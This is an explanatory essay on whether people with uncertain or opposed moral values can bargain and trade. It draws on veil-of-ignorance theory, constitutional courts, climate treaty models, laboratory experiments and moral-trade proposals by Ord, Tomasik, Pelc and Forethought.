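If it is too late to lock anything in, the same member still prefers the split, because 0.707 is better than an even chance of losing everything. She now prefers it because she fears losing a struggle, and that reason doesn't depend on what she will believe later.

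Most people probably fall between these extremes, and their attitude may depend on what they expect to change their values. Paul, who thinks animals don't matter, might want to provide for a future self who had heard better arguments, but not for one who had given in to pressure from his friends. The illustration works best for people who trust the process that will change their minds.

That trust can also weaken the case for bargaining early. Someone who thinks morality has a right answer may care only about how much of the land goes to the right view, whoever holds it. If either view could be right, an equal split guarantees the right one half the land, which she scores at 0.707. If the winner takes all, her expected score equals the chance that the winning view is right. So if she thinks reflection will lead the majority to the right answer more than about 71 percent of the time, she should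 prefer to let everyone reflect and the larger camp take all the land.

### Agreements behind a veil

Philosophers and economists have often used this kind of ignorance to work out what would be fair. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi asked which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of becoming any of its members, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He concluded that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

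In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents, their religion or their moral outlook, or whether most people share it. He argued that they would insist on equal liberty of conscience, since none of them could accept gambling with convictions that might matter more to them than anything else. He didn't let them assign odds to the different positions, so his argument doesn't rely on even chances like those in the land example. He also thought they should agree only to principles they could still honour once they knew who they were.

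Both veils are imaginary, so reflection can't remove them. A committed ecologist can always ask what she would have agreed to before she knew her own views. It is harder to say why she should act on the answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Members of the winning camp could admit that they would have agreed to share the land, but point out that they never did.

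Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, considered applying the idea to its own budget. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that people with different values would probably agree, behind a veil of ignorance, that whoever ended up with the money should support several worldviews. His argument assumed strongly diminishing returns to spending everything on one worldview, as in the land example.

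In 2018, Open Philanthropy went further and imagined its worldviews making deals with each other. In one example, a worldview that prioritises the long-term future makes a deal with one that focuses on the next few decades. The long-term view gets more than its original share of the money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century turns out to be above some level, and the near-term view gets more if the risk is below some lower level. Both can expect to gain because each gets extra money when that money is most useful by its own standards.

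The two worldviews never made this deal, and by 2018 Open Philanthropy already knew a lot about the risks. It proposed to honour the deal anyway and called it a "fairness agreement", meaning one that the worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. A worldview would get more money if its opportunities looked better than anyone would have expected beforehand. Open Philanthropy thought this favoured the long-term view, partly because of its beliefs about advanced AI and partly because few other donors were trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. It described itself as "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements.

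One problem is that the terms depend on how far back you place the agreement. Worldviews bargaining in 1900 would have had different expectations from those bargaining in 2000, so they would have counted different things as a surprise. Open Philanthropy could enforce an agreement more easily than the owners of the land could, because the same funders controlled the money whichever worldview did well. The funders could also choose to care about views they might come to hold. Open Philanthropy suggested setting each worldview's share by something like "the probability that one would endorse this worldview as correct" after extensive reflection.

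The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder case in 2014. He imagined a deal between Tom, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible over all of time, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about her own near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support an unimaginably large amount of computation, and so of life, or only about 10¹²⁰ operations. Tom has far more use for money in the larger universe, so he promises Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe is the smaller one, in return for $100,000 from her if it is the larger one. Both expect to benefit, but they have to agree before they find out which universe they live in.

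Dai then applied this to a person who is unsure of her values and acts on the decisions of an imaginary parliament. Her utilitarian delegates would have traded away their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. The best current evidence points to the smaller universe, so the other delegates should now be in charge, and she should hardly care how much happiness the universe could hold. Dai noticed that he still seemed to care. He didn't settle whether he should act as if his delegates had made the trade, and he thought the puzzle counted against the parliamentary model. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) accepts that a utilitarian may reject the argument.

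A person could avoid the puzzle by honouring only the deals that her delegates would have made if they had known what she knows now. Tom would then not be bound by his delegates' bet on a large universe. But the same rule would free the winning camp from its promise to share the land, since it would not have made that promise if it had known it would win. Anyone who wants the protection of agreements made behind a veil of ignorance has to accept being bound by some that look bad once she knows more.

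### Would the views in a divided mind vote to study ethics?

The Hirshleifer effect can arise within one person when her moral views bargain with each other. The Happier Lives Institute imagines a philanthropist who is 40 percent sure of a view that favours AI safety and 60 percent sure of one that favours fighting poverty. She could divide her money now or study more moral philosophy first, and she suspects that study would leave her evenly split. Each view has a representative who is certain that the view is right and who receives money in proportion to the philanthropist's credence in it. The AI safety representative would gain from study and the poverty representative would lose. (The institute has them the other way round, apparently by mistake.) It is hard to see how the two could agree on whether to study, or what they could learn, since neither has any doubts.

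The institute suggests adding some undecided representatives, who could use study to find out which side to join, but leaves the question open. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem because it treats the philanthropist as a single decision-maker, so Good's theorem applies and free study can't lower her expected score.

There is also something odd about her forecast. A person with coherent credences can't expect study to move them in a particular direction, because if she did, she should move them already. At most, she can expect them to spread out. Suppose, as another illustration, that study is equally likely to lower her credence in the AI safety view to 20 percent or raise it to 60. The average is still 40. If each representative values money by the square root of its share, their expected scores are:

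| Representative | No study | Study, using the philanthropist's probabilities | Study, if the representative is certain that its own view is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Poverty | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Study slightly lowers both representatives' scores when they use the philanthropist's own probabilities, because each faces more risk to its budget and gets no more money on average. Both should therefore vote against it. But a representative that is certain of its view will expect the evidence to favour that view. If the AI safety view is true, the chance that study will support it rises from 50 to 75 percent. The poverty representative can reason the same way about its own view. Both then vote for study, each expecting to gain at the other's expense.

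Hirshleifer had noticed the same pattern in horse racing. Suppose a race costs $100 to run, and finding out which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner convinced his horse will win might expect to make $90 by betting on it, which isn't enough for him to pay for the race by himself. But several owners, each convinced their own horse will win, will happily share the cost. When people disagree, each thinks he already knows what the news will be, so they may spend far more on getting it than it is worth to the group.

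The landowners could make the same mistake if they already held firm, opposing views. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists are each 80 percent sure that open reflection would bring most people to their side. Each camp then values waiting at 0.8 and an equal split today at 0.707, so both reject the split, even though only one can win.

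## Have groups agreed more easily when they did not know where they would stand?

In a model with invented numbers, the landowners would have agreed to share their land if they had bargained before counting the camps. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on people who are unsure of their moral views. The nearest evidence concerns politicians who don't know whether they will hold power, countries that don't know how badly climate change will hurt them, and students who don't know what income they will draw. They all know what they want but are unsure whether they will be in a position to get it.

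### Constitutions, and courts as insurance

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution, even if they quarrel over almost every law made under it, because it is harder to predict whom a constitution will benefit. A wheat farmer knows what a wheat subsidy will do for her. But a voting rule may last for decades and apply to questions nobody has thought of yet, so she can't tell how often she will be in the majority. Even if she is selfish, she does best to choose a rule that would suit someone in almost any position, and so does everyone else. Rawls's veil is imaginary, but Buchanan and Tullock thought people really are this uncertain about their interests when they choose general, long-lasting rules.

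In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2002) doubts that real constitutions come about in such a public-spirited way, citing evidence that the drafters' short-term interests usually dominate. But he thinks uncertainty about power still explains why drafters would create a court that can strike down their own laws. A party that may lose the next election can use the court to challenge whoever wins, so the court is a kind of insurance. The party should want one if the chance of losing, multiplied by the harm from losing, is greater than the burden of putting up with the judges. Unlike the landowners, the party doesn't need to dislike risk. If it expects to spend more time out of power than in it, it benefits on average from limits on the government.

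France illustrates the idea. Charles de Gaulle was confident of his popularity when he shaped the 1958 constitution. It created a constitutional council that could review laws only before they took effect, and ordinary citizens could not bring cases to it. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, who led a small party in a coalition, let minority groups in parliament bring cases too, a right his party could expect to need later.

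Ginsburg tested the theory on 18 post-communist countries. He measured uncertainty by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, usually at the first election after the constitution, and compared it with three features of each court: the number of judges, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases. As he predicted, courts tended to be weaker on all three measures where one party was dominant. Only the results for the number of judges and for an index combining all three measures were statistically significant. The number of judges is a rather indirect sign of a court's strength.

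Larger studies broadly support him. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives adoption, and no general evidence that federalism, new ideas or international norms do. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *The Demand for Insurance*, add that the severity of losing office matters as well as its likelihood, since some countries imprison, exile or kill former leaders. They found that democracies had more independent courts when the likelihood and severity of losing office, taken together, gave leaders more to fear. Davis (2025), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, extends the argument to autocrats who fear reprisals after losing power.

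Other scholars see the link between political competition and courts differently. *Judges and Politicians* sets out a theory that competition makes courts less independent in countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak governments need obedient judges more than strong ones do. In *Political competition and judicial independence*, Boston and colleagues (2023) argue that independent courts can arise unplanned, because courts fill the gap when a legislature is too ineffective to make policy or restrain judges.

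Even if Ginsburg's results support the insurance theory, they can't show whether uncertainty made politicians more likely to agree. He argues that courts help parties conclude constitutional bargains that might otherwise fail, but every country in his sample had already adopted a constitution. His results therefore concern only what uncertain politicians agreed to.

Politicians may also see an agreement differently once they know who has won. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while they were helping to write the constitution of 1948. After winning power, they delayed setting it up, and it began work only in 1956. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court as an insult to popular sovereignty, but championed it once they were in opposition. Both sides could reverse their positions on the court without changing their views about what a good society looks like.

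### Climate treaties before and after the news

Economists have modeled whether countries would cooperate more on climate change if they learned less about it first. There is no world government to enforce a treaty, so in these models a treaty lasts only if each member does at least as well by staying as by leaving.

Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph studied the question in *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (2008). In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, twenty identical countries each earn $100 by polluting. Each country's pollution harms every country, including itself, by either $11 or $55. The two figures are equally likely, so the expected harm is $33.

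1. A country acting alone gives up $100 to save itself $33, so it pollutes.
2. If three countries stop together, each saves $99, which is not quite enough. If four stop, each saves $132. A treaty therefore needs four members.
3. It also can't keep more than four. In a treaty of five, any member could leave and still benefit, because the other four would carry on.
4. Suppose the countries learn the true harm before they decide whether to join. If it is $55, two countries save $110 each by stopping, so the treaty shrinks to two members. If it is $11, the treaty needs ten.

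So the treaty shrinks when cutting pollution would do the most good. The world's expected gain falls from $2,240 without the news to $1,600 with it. Kolstad and Ulph found that learning generally lowers the total benefit in models of this kind, a result similar to the Hirshleifer effect.

However, the countries in this example are all in the same position, so there is no uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose. Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo separated the two kinds of uncertainty in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (2013). They also let countries choose how much to cut emissions, whereas the simplified model allows only all or nothing. With that choice, learning tends to help when countries are unsure how much everyone will suffer, because they can match their cuts to the danger, but it can destroy the treaty when they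 are unsure how the benefits will be divided.

A small example with three countries shows how. Cutting pollution costs a country half the square of the amount it cuts, and every country gains 1 from each unit that any of them cuts. Treaty members take each other's benefits into account, so each cuts 3 units. The total is 9, and each country scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, it cuts only 1 unit and the others cut 2 each. The total falls to 5, and the country that left scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. It gains nothing by leaving, so the treaty barely holds.

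Now suppose the countries learn that a unit is worth 0.5 to one, 1 to another and 1.5 to the third. The average is the same as before, and so are the cuts the treaty requires.

| Value of each unit cut | Score inside the treaty | Score after leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5.6 |

The country with the least at stake leaves. The other two can't sustain a treaty, because the middle country would score 2.4 in the pair and 2.5 with no treaty. No other pair lasts either, so there is no treaty after the news, although all three countries were in one before it.

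The table also suggests that a payment between countries could keep them in the treaty. The country with the most at stake is 3.4 better off staying than leaving, while the country with the least at stake needs 2.6 to stay. If the first pays the second 3, both stay. Finus and Pintassilgo also found that payments can repair the damage from learning. In their account, learning is mainly a threat when it reveals unequal interests and countries can't compensate each other.

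### Laboratory veils

Experimenters can create uncertainty about a person's interests. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland to choose a rule for distributing income among themselves. Most of the students then received an income at random. In some sessions, they instead had to earn it at a task they learned about only after choosing the rule.

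The groups could choose a rule that maximised the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, as Harsanyi recommended. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987) reports that students in the early sessions prepared by individually choosing a rule and drawing slips from a bag. Each slip showed what the student had earned under that rule and what they would have earned under the others.

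Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, 76 reached one. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the organisers stopped the discussion after five minutes. About 78 percent of groups chose a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average, and only one chose Rawls's rule. The guaranteed minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year.

This is an impressive rate of agreement, but measuring how much the veil contributed to it would require a comparison with groups whose members already knew their incomes. Students outside Poland could also talk for as long as they liked, and many of them started with similar views. Before the discussion, the guaranteed minimum had the highest average support, except among members of the groups that later chose to maximise average income.

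Later experiments compared people who had reasoned behind a veil of ignorance with people who had not, though they studied individuals, not groups. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one, Americans decided whether a $200 donation should cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States (described in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?*, 2020). Some first imagined that they had a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American, and they were more likely to choose the Indian charity. Across the experiments, the exercise made people more likely to choose whatever did the most good overall.

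To check whether the exercise worked only by making people think about probabilities, the researchers changed the odds in a dilemma about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which matches the numbers of people involved, and another imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The first group was more likely to approve of saving the pedestrians.

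A follow-up during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to measuring agreement. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. In the first study, with 414 people, 66 percent of those who did the exercise and 53 percent of the others approved of saving the younger patient. In a replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. The replication was large enough to compare age groups:

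| Age of participant | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups disappeared among people who passed a comprehension check, but with everyone included it only narrowed from 32 points to 8. People who did the exercise failed the check more often, and the oldest group, after those failures were excluded, had only 37 people who did the exercise and 73 who didn't. The exercise left plenty of disagreement within each age group, since almost 40 percent still rejected the majority choice. It removed much of the disagreement that came from people favouring patients of their own age, but couldn't be expected to settle a dispute between "first come, first served" and saving the most years of life.

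The details of the veil may matter too. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno and colleagues, 2023) compared a veil based on Rawls's theory with one based on Harsanyi's, again using cases about self-driving cars. The veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

### When not knowing gets in the way

Uncertainty about interests can also prevent agreement. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how voters could reject a reform that most of them would welcome once they had it.

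In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, a trade reform would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But if 49 people knew they would gain, and the other 51 knew only that two of them would gain and 49 would lose, each of the 51 would have an expected loss of about 76 cents (2/51 × $5 − 49/51 × $1). They would all vote against the reform, and it would fail.

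This doesn't contradict Buchanan and Tullock, because the voters are not equally uncertain. If none of the 100 knew anything about their own prospects, each would expect to gain $2.06 and the vote would be unanimous:

| What voters know about their own prospects | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will gain | 100 | 0 |
| 49 know they will gain, 51 are unsure | 49 | 51 |
| Everyone knows who will gain | 51 | 49 |

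Groups agree most easily when no one knows where they will stand, and least easily when only some members know. Information that reaches only part of a group can therefore block a deal, and further information can make the deal possible again.

The harm can last, because voters who reject the reform never find out which two of them would have gained. If a government imposed it anyway, those two would join the 49 certain winners to form a majority for keeping it. Fernandez and Rodrik suggested that this could explain why some trade reforms that governments forced through against strong opposition later won support. The certain winners could offer to compensate the losers, but after the reform they would belong to a majority with no reason to pay, so the uncertain voters have good reason not to trust the offer.

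Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a different problem in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). In their experiments, groups of ten people could contribute to a common effort to prevent a disaster that would cost all of them money. They first proposed targets and made pledges, but neither was binding. Groups usually managed to cooperate when they knew that 150 units would prevent the disaster, even if they didn't know how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the amount needed was somewhere between 100 and 200 units.

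A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each unit costs its contributor €1 and the disaster would cost each player €15. If the players know the threshold is 150 and the others have given 140, the last player can pay €10 to avoid losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional unit in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the contributor, so each player keeps the euro.

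In another experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide. Here more precise information about a shared danger made people more cooperative. All the players were in the same position throughout, so their uncertainty gave them no reason to protect the weak or the unlucky.

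### Which features carry over to moral views

A party that loses an election keeps its goals, so it welcomes a court that protects losers. The insurance argument therefore applies to doubt about moral views only for people who, like the landowners, want to satisfy whatever view they end up with.

Elections also keep renewing the uncertainty that makes courts attractive. A party that wins this year may lose in four years, so it has some reason to leave the court alone even while in office. A person who has settled her moral views, by contrast, may never again seriously expect to change them. If a bargain relied on her doubts, she would then permanently lose her reason to keep it, unless she also feared losing power.

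Fernandez and Rodrik's model of voters suggests that agreement depends partly on how evenly doubt is spread. People reflect at different speeds, and some never had much doubt. A community in which half the members are already sure of their values may therefore find it harder to agree than one in which everyone is undecided. Students agreed easily before drawing their incomes, but none of them knew what they would draw, so their agreement is a poor guide to a community where only some people are unsure.

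Payments kept the treaty in the three-country example from failing because money is useful to any government. They can do the same for an agreement between moral opponents only if each side controls something the other values. Barrett and Dannenberg's result is less relevant to moral uncertainty because the danger point in their game is a fact about the world, which nobody could find by reflecting on their values.

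The ventilator study gives some reason to hope that a veil can work even on people who know where they stand. Its older participants knew their own age, yet many judged differently after imagining they might be 25. But they only had to imagine being in someone else's position, while a convinced ecologist would have to imagine that she might have been a welfarist and then give weight to a view she believes is wrong.

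## Can people who are certain of opposed values still trade?

A convinced ecologist can make a deal with the welfarists without giving their view any weight. Like Victoria and Paul, she can trade without moral doubt, as long as the other side can provide something she wants.

Ord gives the example of two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca opposes gun control and plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a new bill. Christopher supports the bill and plans to give $1,000 to a charity campaigning for it. An onlooker points out that their donations will cancel out and suggests that they both give the money to Oxfam, which they both admire. Each would rather spend their own $1,000 on the fight over the bill, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to a stand-off, so they agree.

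The deal can work even if the two had planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 to match Rebecca and still give $9,000 to his own side. Ord also considers what happens if each of them overrates their own campaigners, as people may well do when they think they have the better arguments. Suppose Rebecca believes that her side's campaigners are twice as effective. She would then value $1,000 for each of the two opposing charities as much as $500 for her own alone, so she should accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for her charity. Even if she thought the other side's money would achieve nothing, a dollar for Oxfam would only have to be more than half as good.

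### Finding an option that both sides prefer

Ord plots the options on a graph by their two scores. The deals that both parties would accept lie above and to the right of the default, his name for the disagreement point. Ideally, the parties would choose a Pareto optimal deal, meaning that no other option is better for one party without being worse for the other. If they bargain badly, they may end up with something worse.

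Sometimes no single outcome is better for both people than the default. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would get more done together, but each would rather work alone on her own project than help with the other's. Suppose working alone scores 50 for each, while teaming up scores 90 for the person whose project they choose and 45 for her helper. Neither will simply agree to help, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected score of 67.5. They could also take turns each week, or the person whose project is chosen could move some of her charitable giving to a cause her helper prefers.

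Tomasik also uses a graph, to explain how his deep ecologists and animal welfarists can get more from a compromise than from a fight. As the odds of winning change, the expected results of fighting trace a straight line from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. The possible compromises lie on a curve that bulges above this line, because each side can start by giving up the things it cares about least. Economists call a curve of this shape concave. In one version, Tomasik uses this formula:

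ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² / 100

On this curve, an equal compromise is worth about 62 to each side. If the welfarists have only a 20 percent chance of winning, Nash's bargaining formula gives them about 34 and the ecologists about 88, so both still do better than they would by fighting. The ecologists are sure the welfarists are wrong and concede this much only because the welfarists might win. With a 2 percent chance of winning, the welfarists would get about 9, and with no chance they would get nothing.

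### When both groups are certain

In the earlier illustration of pure and mixed use, one group decided alone. Suppose now that its rival has equal resources and faces the same choice, and that both groups have become certain of their own views. Pure use of a group's resources still scores 100 on its own view and 0 on the other's, and mixed use scores 80 on its own view and 60 on the other's. Each group adds up the scores, on its own view, of how both groups use their resources. The table gives the first group's total, then the second group's.

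| | Second group uses its resources purely | Second group mixes |
|---|---|---|
| First group uses its resources purely | 100, 100 | 160, 80 |
| First group mixes | 80, 160 | 140, 140 |

The groups face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if they both mix than if neither does, but each gets 20 more by not mixing, whatever the other does. If both act on that incentive, each ends up with 100.

The dilemma didn't exist while both groups were less than 75 percent sure of their own views. Each would have chosen mixed use without a contract, and the outcome would have scored 140 on both views. Groups that are certain can still reach that outcome, but neither has a reason of its own to choose mixed use, so they need some form of enforcement.

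The groups may also reach certainty at different times. If the first becomes certain while the second is still 60 percent sure, the first can switch to pure use while the second goes on mixing. The first group then scores 160, more than any fair bargain would give it, so it has no reason to negotiate until the second group stops mixing.

### How enforcement can replace doubt

One solution is to play the game repeatedly. Suppose the groups choose again every year, and each permanently abandons the deal if it catches the other cheating. A group that cheats gains 20 points in the first year but loses 40 in every later year. Keeping the deal is therefore worthwhile if, each year, there is at least a one in three chance that the relationship will last another year.

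Tomasik points to tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma competed with one another. The successful strategies never cheated first, but answered cheating with cheating and cooperation with cooperation. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should offer cooperation first, and withdraw it temporarily if others don't return it. He thinks this could work even without a formal authority. However, he treats a race to build the first artificial general intelligence as a dilemma the sides face only once, although they have many smaller chances to cooperate along the way.

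Repetition helps only if each side can find out what the other did. Ord calls confidence about this "factual trust". A greengrocer's customer can see the vegetables, but Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could promise to vote for Ralph Nader if a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Thousands of people could post offers, but because the ballot was secret, they couldn't check whether their partners had voted as promised.

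Donors can at least show each other their receipts at the end of the tax year. Checks like this don't have to be very reliable if the relationship is likely to last. In the illustration, if there is a 90 percent chance of another year, each group needs only about a 6 percent chance per year of catching a cheat. That requirement rises to 50 percent if the chance of another year is only 50 percent.

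For a one-time deal, Ord suggests that both parties put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break their word. A court wouldn't force Paul to stay vegetarian, but it could make him pay for eating meat. Cheating gains a group 20 points, so a deposit worth a little over 200 points would deter it even if the rival group caught only one violation in ten.

Enforcement becomes harder when the parties are far apart. Tomasik asks how factions could monitor a bargain that covers several galaxies, when nobody could stop a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors. He thinks it might work better for each galaxy to have supporters of every faction, who could keep one another in check locally. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful about technology, and expects that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible and search for deals on people's behalf, at very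 little cost compared with the gains.

Some moral views also make their holders easier to trust. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge actions by their results, a person should break a deal once she has what she wanted, if nobody could punish her or damage her reputation. Someone who is certain that breaking promises is wrong would keep the deal. So a person who resolves her moral doubts by accepting a strict duty of honesty may become a better trading partner, however firmly she rejects the other side's goals.

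### Paying for what you would have got anyway

Ord distinguishes factual trust from "counterfactual trust", which is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Receipts and escrow don't provide counterfactual trust, and it is harder to establish in longer deals because it is hard to know what someone would otherwise have been doing in ten years' time. Customers can easily have this trust in a greengrocer, because he wouldn't have given them the vegetables for free. Friends have more trouble, because each already wants to help the other.

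Certainty should make this problem easier. A group that is 70 percent sure of its own view would choose mixed use anyway, so a rival that paid for it would be wasting its money. If the group is known to be certain, its rival can be confident that the payment will change what the group does. Someone who has finished reflecting is also less likely to adopt the other side's view partway through the deal.

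But this gives people a reason to seem more certain than they are. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, Pelc suggests that political donors could exaggerate the strength of their beliefs to convince the other side that it is getting a better deal.

Pelc models a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which a Democrat and a Republican each redirect $100 from their party to conserving public parks. Suppose, for example, that each donor scores a dollar for their own party at 1, a dollar for the other party at −1, and a dollar for parks at 0.3. The middle column of the table shows the results, and the last column shows the results if both donors care twice as much about their parties.

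| What the donors do | Score with ordinary partisans | Score with stronger partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their parties | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep the deal | 60 | 60 |
| One cheats: the cheat's score | 130 | 230 |
| One cheats: the other donor's score | −70 | −170 |

Pelc expects stronger partisans to find the deal less attractive. In this example, their gain from an honest deal stays at 60, because the political donations still cancel out. The temptation to cheat grows from 70 to 170, and so does the damage from trusting a cheat. Stronger partisans therefore have a greater need for a reliable way to hold each other to the deal.

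A website called Repledge was one attempt at such a system. It planned to match Democratic and Republican donations before the 2012 US election and send the matched money to charities, but it never completed a trade. Ord thinks this was probably because of unresolved legal questions, while Pelc reports that regulators eventually approved the plan and that it failed for lack of money.

### Which values leave room for trade

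Enforcement is useful only if the groups can gain from trading. In the illustration, both groups have linear values, and they gain because mixed use's scores on the two views add up to 140, compared with 100 for pure use. If mixed use scored only 50 on each view, two certain groups that both mixed would get 100 each, the same as they could get without a deal.

Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. In Forethought's example, one view values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom. Supporters of the two views could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Each side might see little value in the other's ideal society, but the shared one could almost fully satisfy both.

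Two parties can gain only a limited amount in this way. As Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out, if they have linear values and control equal resources, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each had. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred different moral views at once, and in most cases there probably isn't one.

Diminishing returns leave room for trade even when no hybrid exists. In another of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine. Tomasik describes an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of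 winning a fight for the whole future, but a compromise could give her nearly everything she wants using only a tiny share of the resources.

Even people with linear values can trade if they want different resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets for the metal to make paperclips, and another that needs stars for the energy to run simulations of happy lives. They can swap planets for stars. Forethought adds that some groups may care more about having resources nearby or soon, or may be more willing to take risks, such as claiming a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

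People can also trade if they care strongly about different issues. Pelc describes a vegetarian who hardly cares what software she uses and an advocate of open-source software who hardly cares what he eats. She gives up proprietary software for a year, and he gives up meat. The trade works because each is nearly indifferent to the other's "pet issue". Pelc argues that if everyone had a different pet issue and no interest in anyone else's, and there were no transaction costs, they could do as well as a population that agreed completely, because everyone would get everyone else's cooperation on the one issue they cared about. This seems plausible for habits like diet and software, which a person can change together, but less so for money, because nobody can give the same dollar to two causes.

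The parties don't even have to disagree about what is good. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. This trade could work even if both sides valued the forest, as long as Bolivia was less willing than Conservation International to give up economic development for it. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since.

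### Which values leave little

Suppose one faction wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Both have linear values, and no object can be both a paperclip and a staple. If the paperclip faction is twice as strong, it is indifferent between getting two thirds of the resources for certain and a two-in-three chance of getting everything. Tomasik accepts that neither side would gain anything from a compromise except avoiding the losses from a fight. But if the staple faction could fit paperclips inside its staples, it would have something to offer in return for a bigger share.

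Forethought warns that people with very similar values may have the least to trade. Suppose Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, so no act of worship can satisfy them both. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values seem closer to Bob's. Moral reflection could therefore bring two people's values closer together and still leave them with less to trade, if they come to want the same resources for slightly different purposes.

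Values with increasing returns can also make an equal split unacceptable. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To her, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so she would rather take an even chance of getting everything than agree to an equal split. If her opponent has similar values, they could use Ord's coin toss, which would give each the same chance of getting everything as an even fight, without the destruction. But it would be hard to make the loser hand over its half.

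Pelc is concerned about political polarisation across a whole society. He argues that it ties religion, culture and morality to party loyalty, so that questions that used to be separate become parts of one large disagreement. A conservative might once have cared intensely about economic freedom and been flexible about social policy or the environment. If she now has a firm party position on everything, she no longer has issues she cares little about and could concede in a trade. Pelc calls this "dimensional collapse". People can still make deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, but only if they find a cause outside the conflict that they both support.

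Reflection could either increase or reduce what people have to trade. Someone who thinks about each issue separately may find that she had no good reason to adopt her party's whole list of positions. She would then have more to trade, even if she became certain about the issues she still cared about. But reflection could instead lead her to a single principle that she applies to everything from diet to taxation. She would then have a view on every question and might be indifferent to very little.

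Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives two reasons to expect linear values to become more common in a technologically advanced society. People who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may be more likely to adopt them. And immensely rich people will already have satisfied their modest wants, so they will spend what is left on selfish or moral goals that still benefit from more resources. Very few people now have firm wishes about distant galaxies, so those who do are easy to satisfy. Forethought doesn't claim to know how much this will change.

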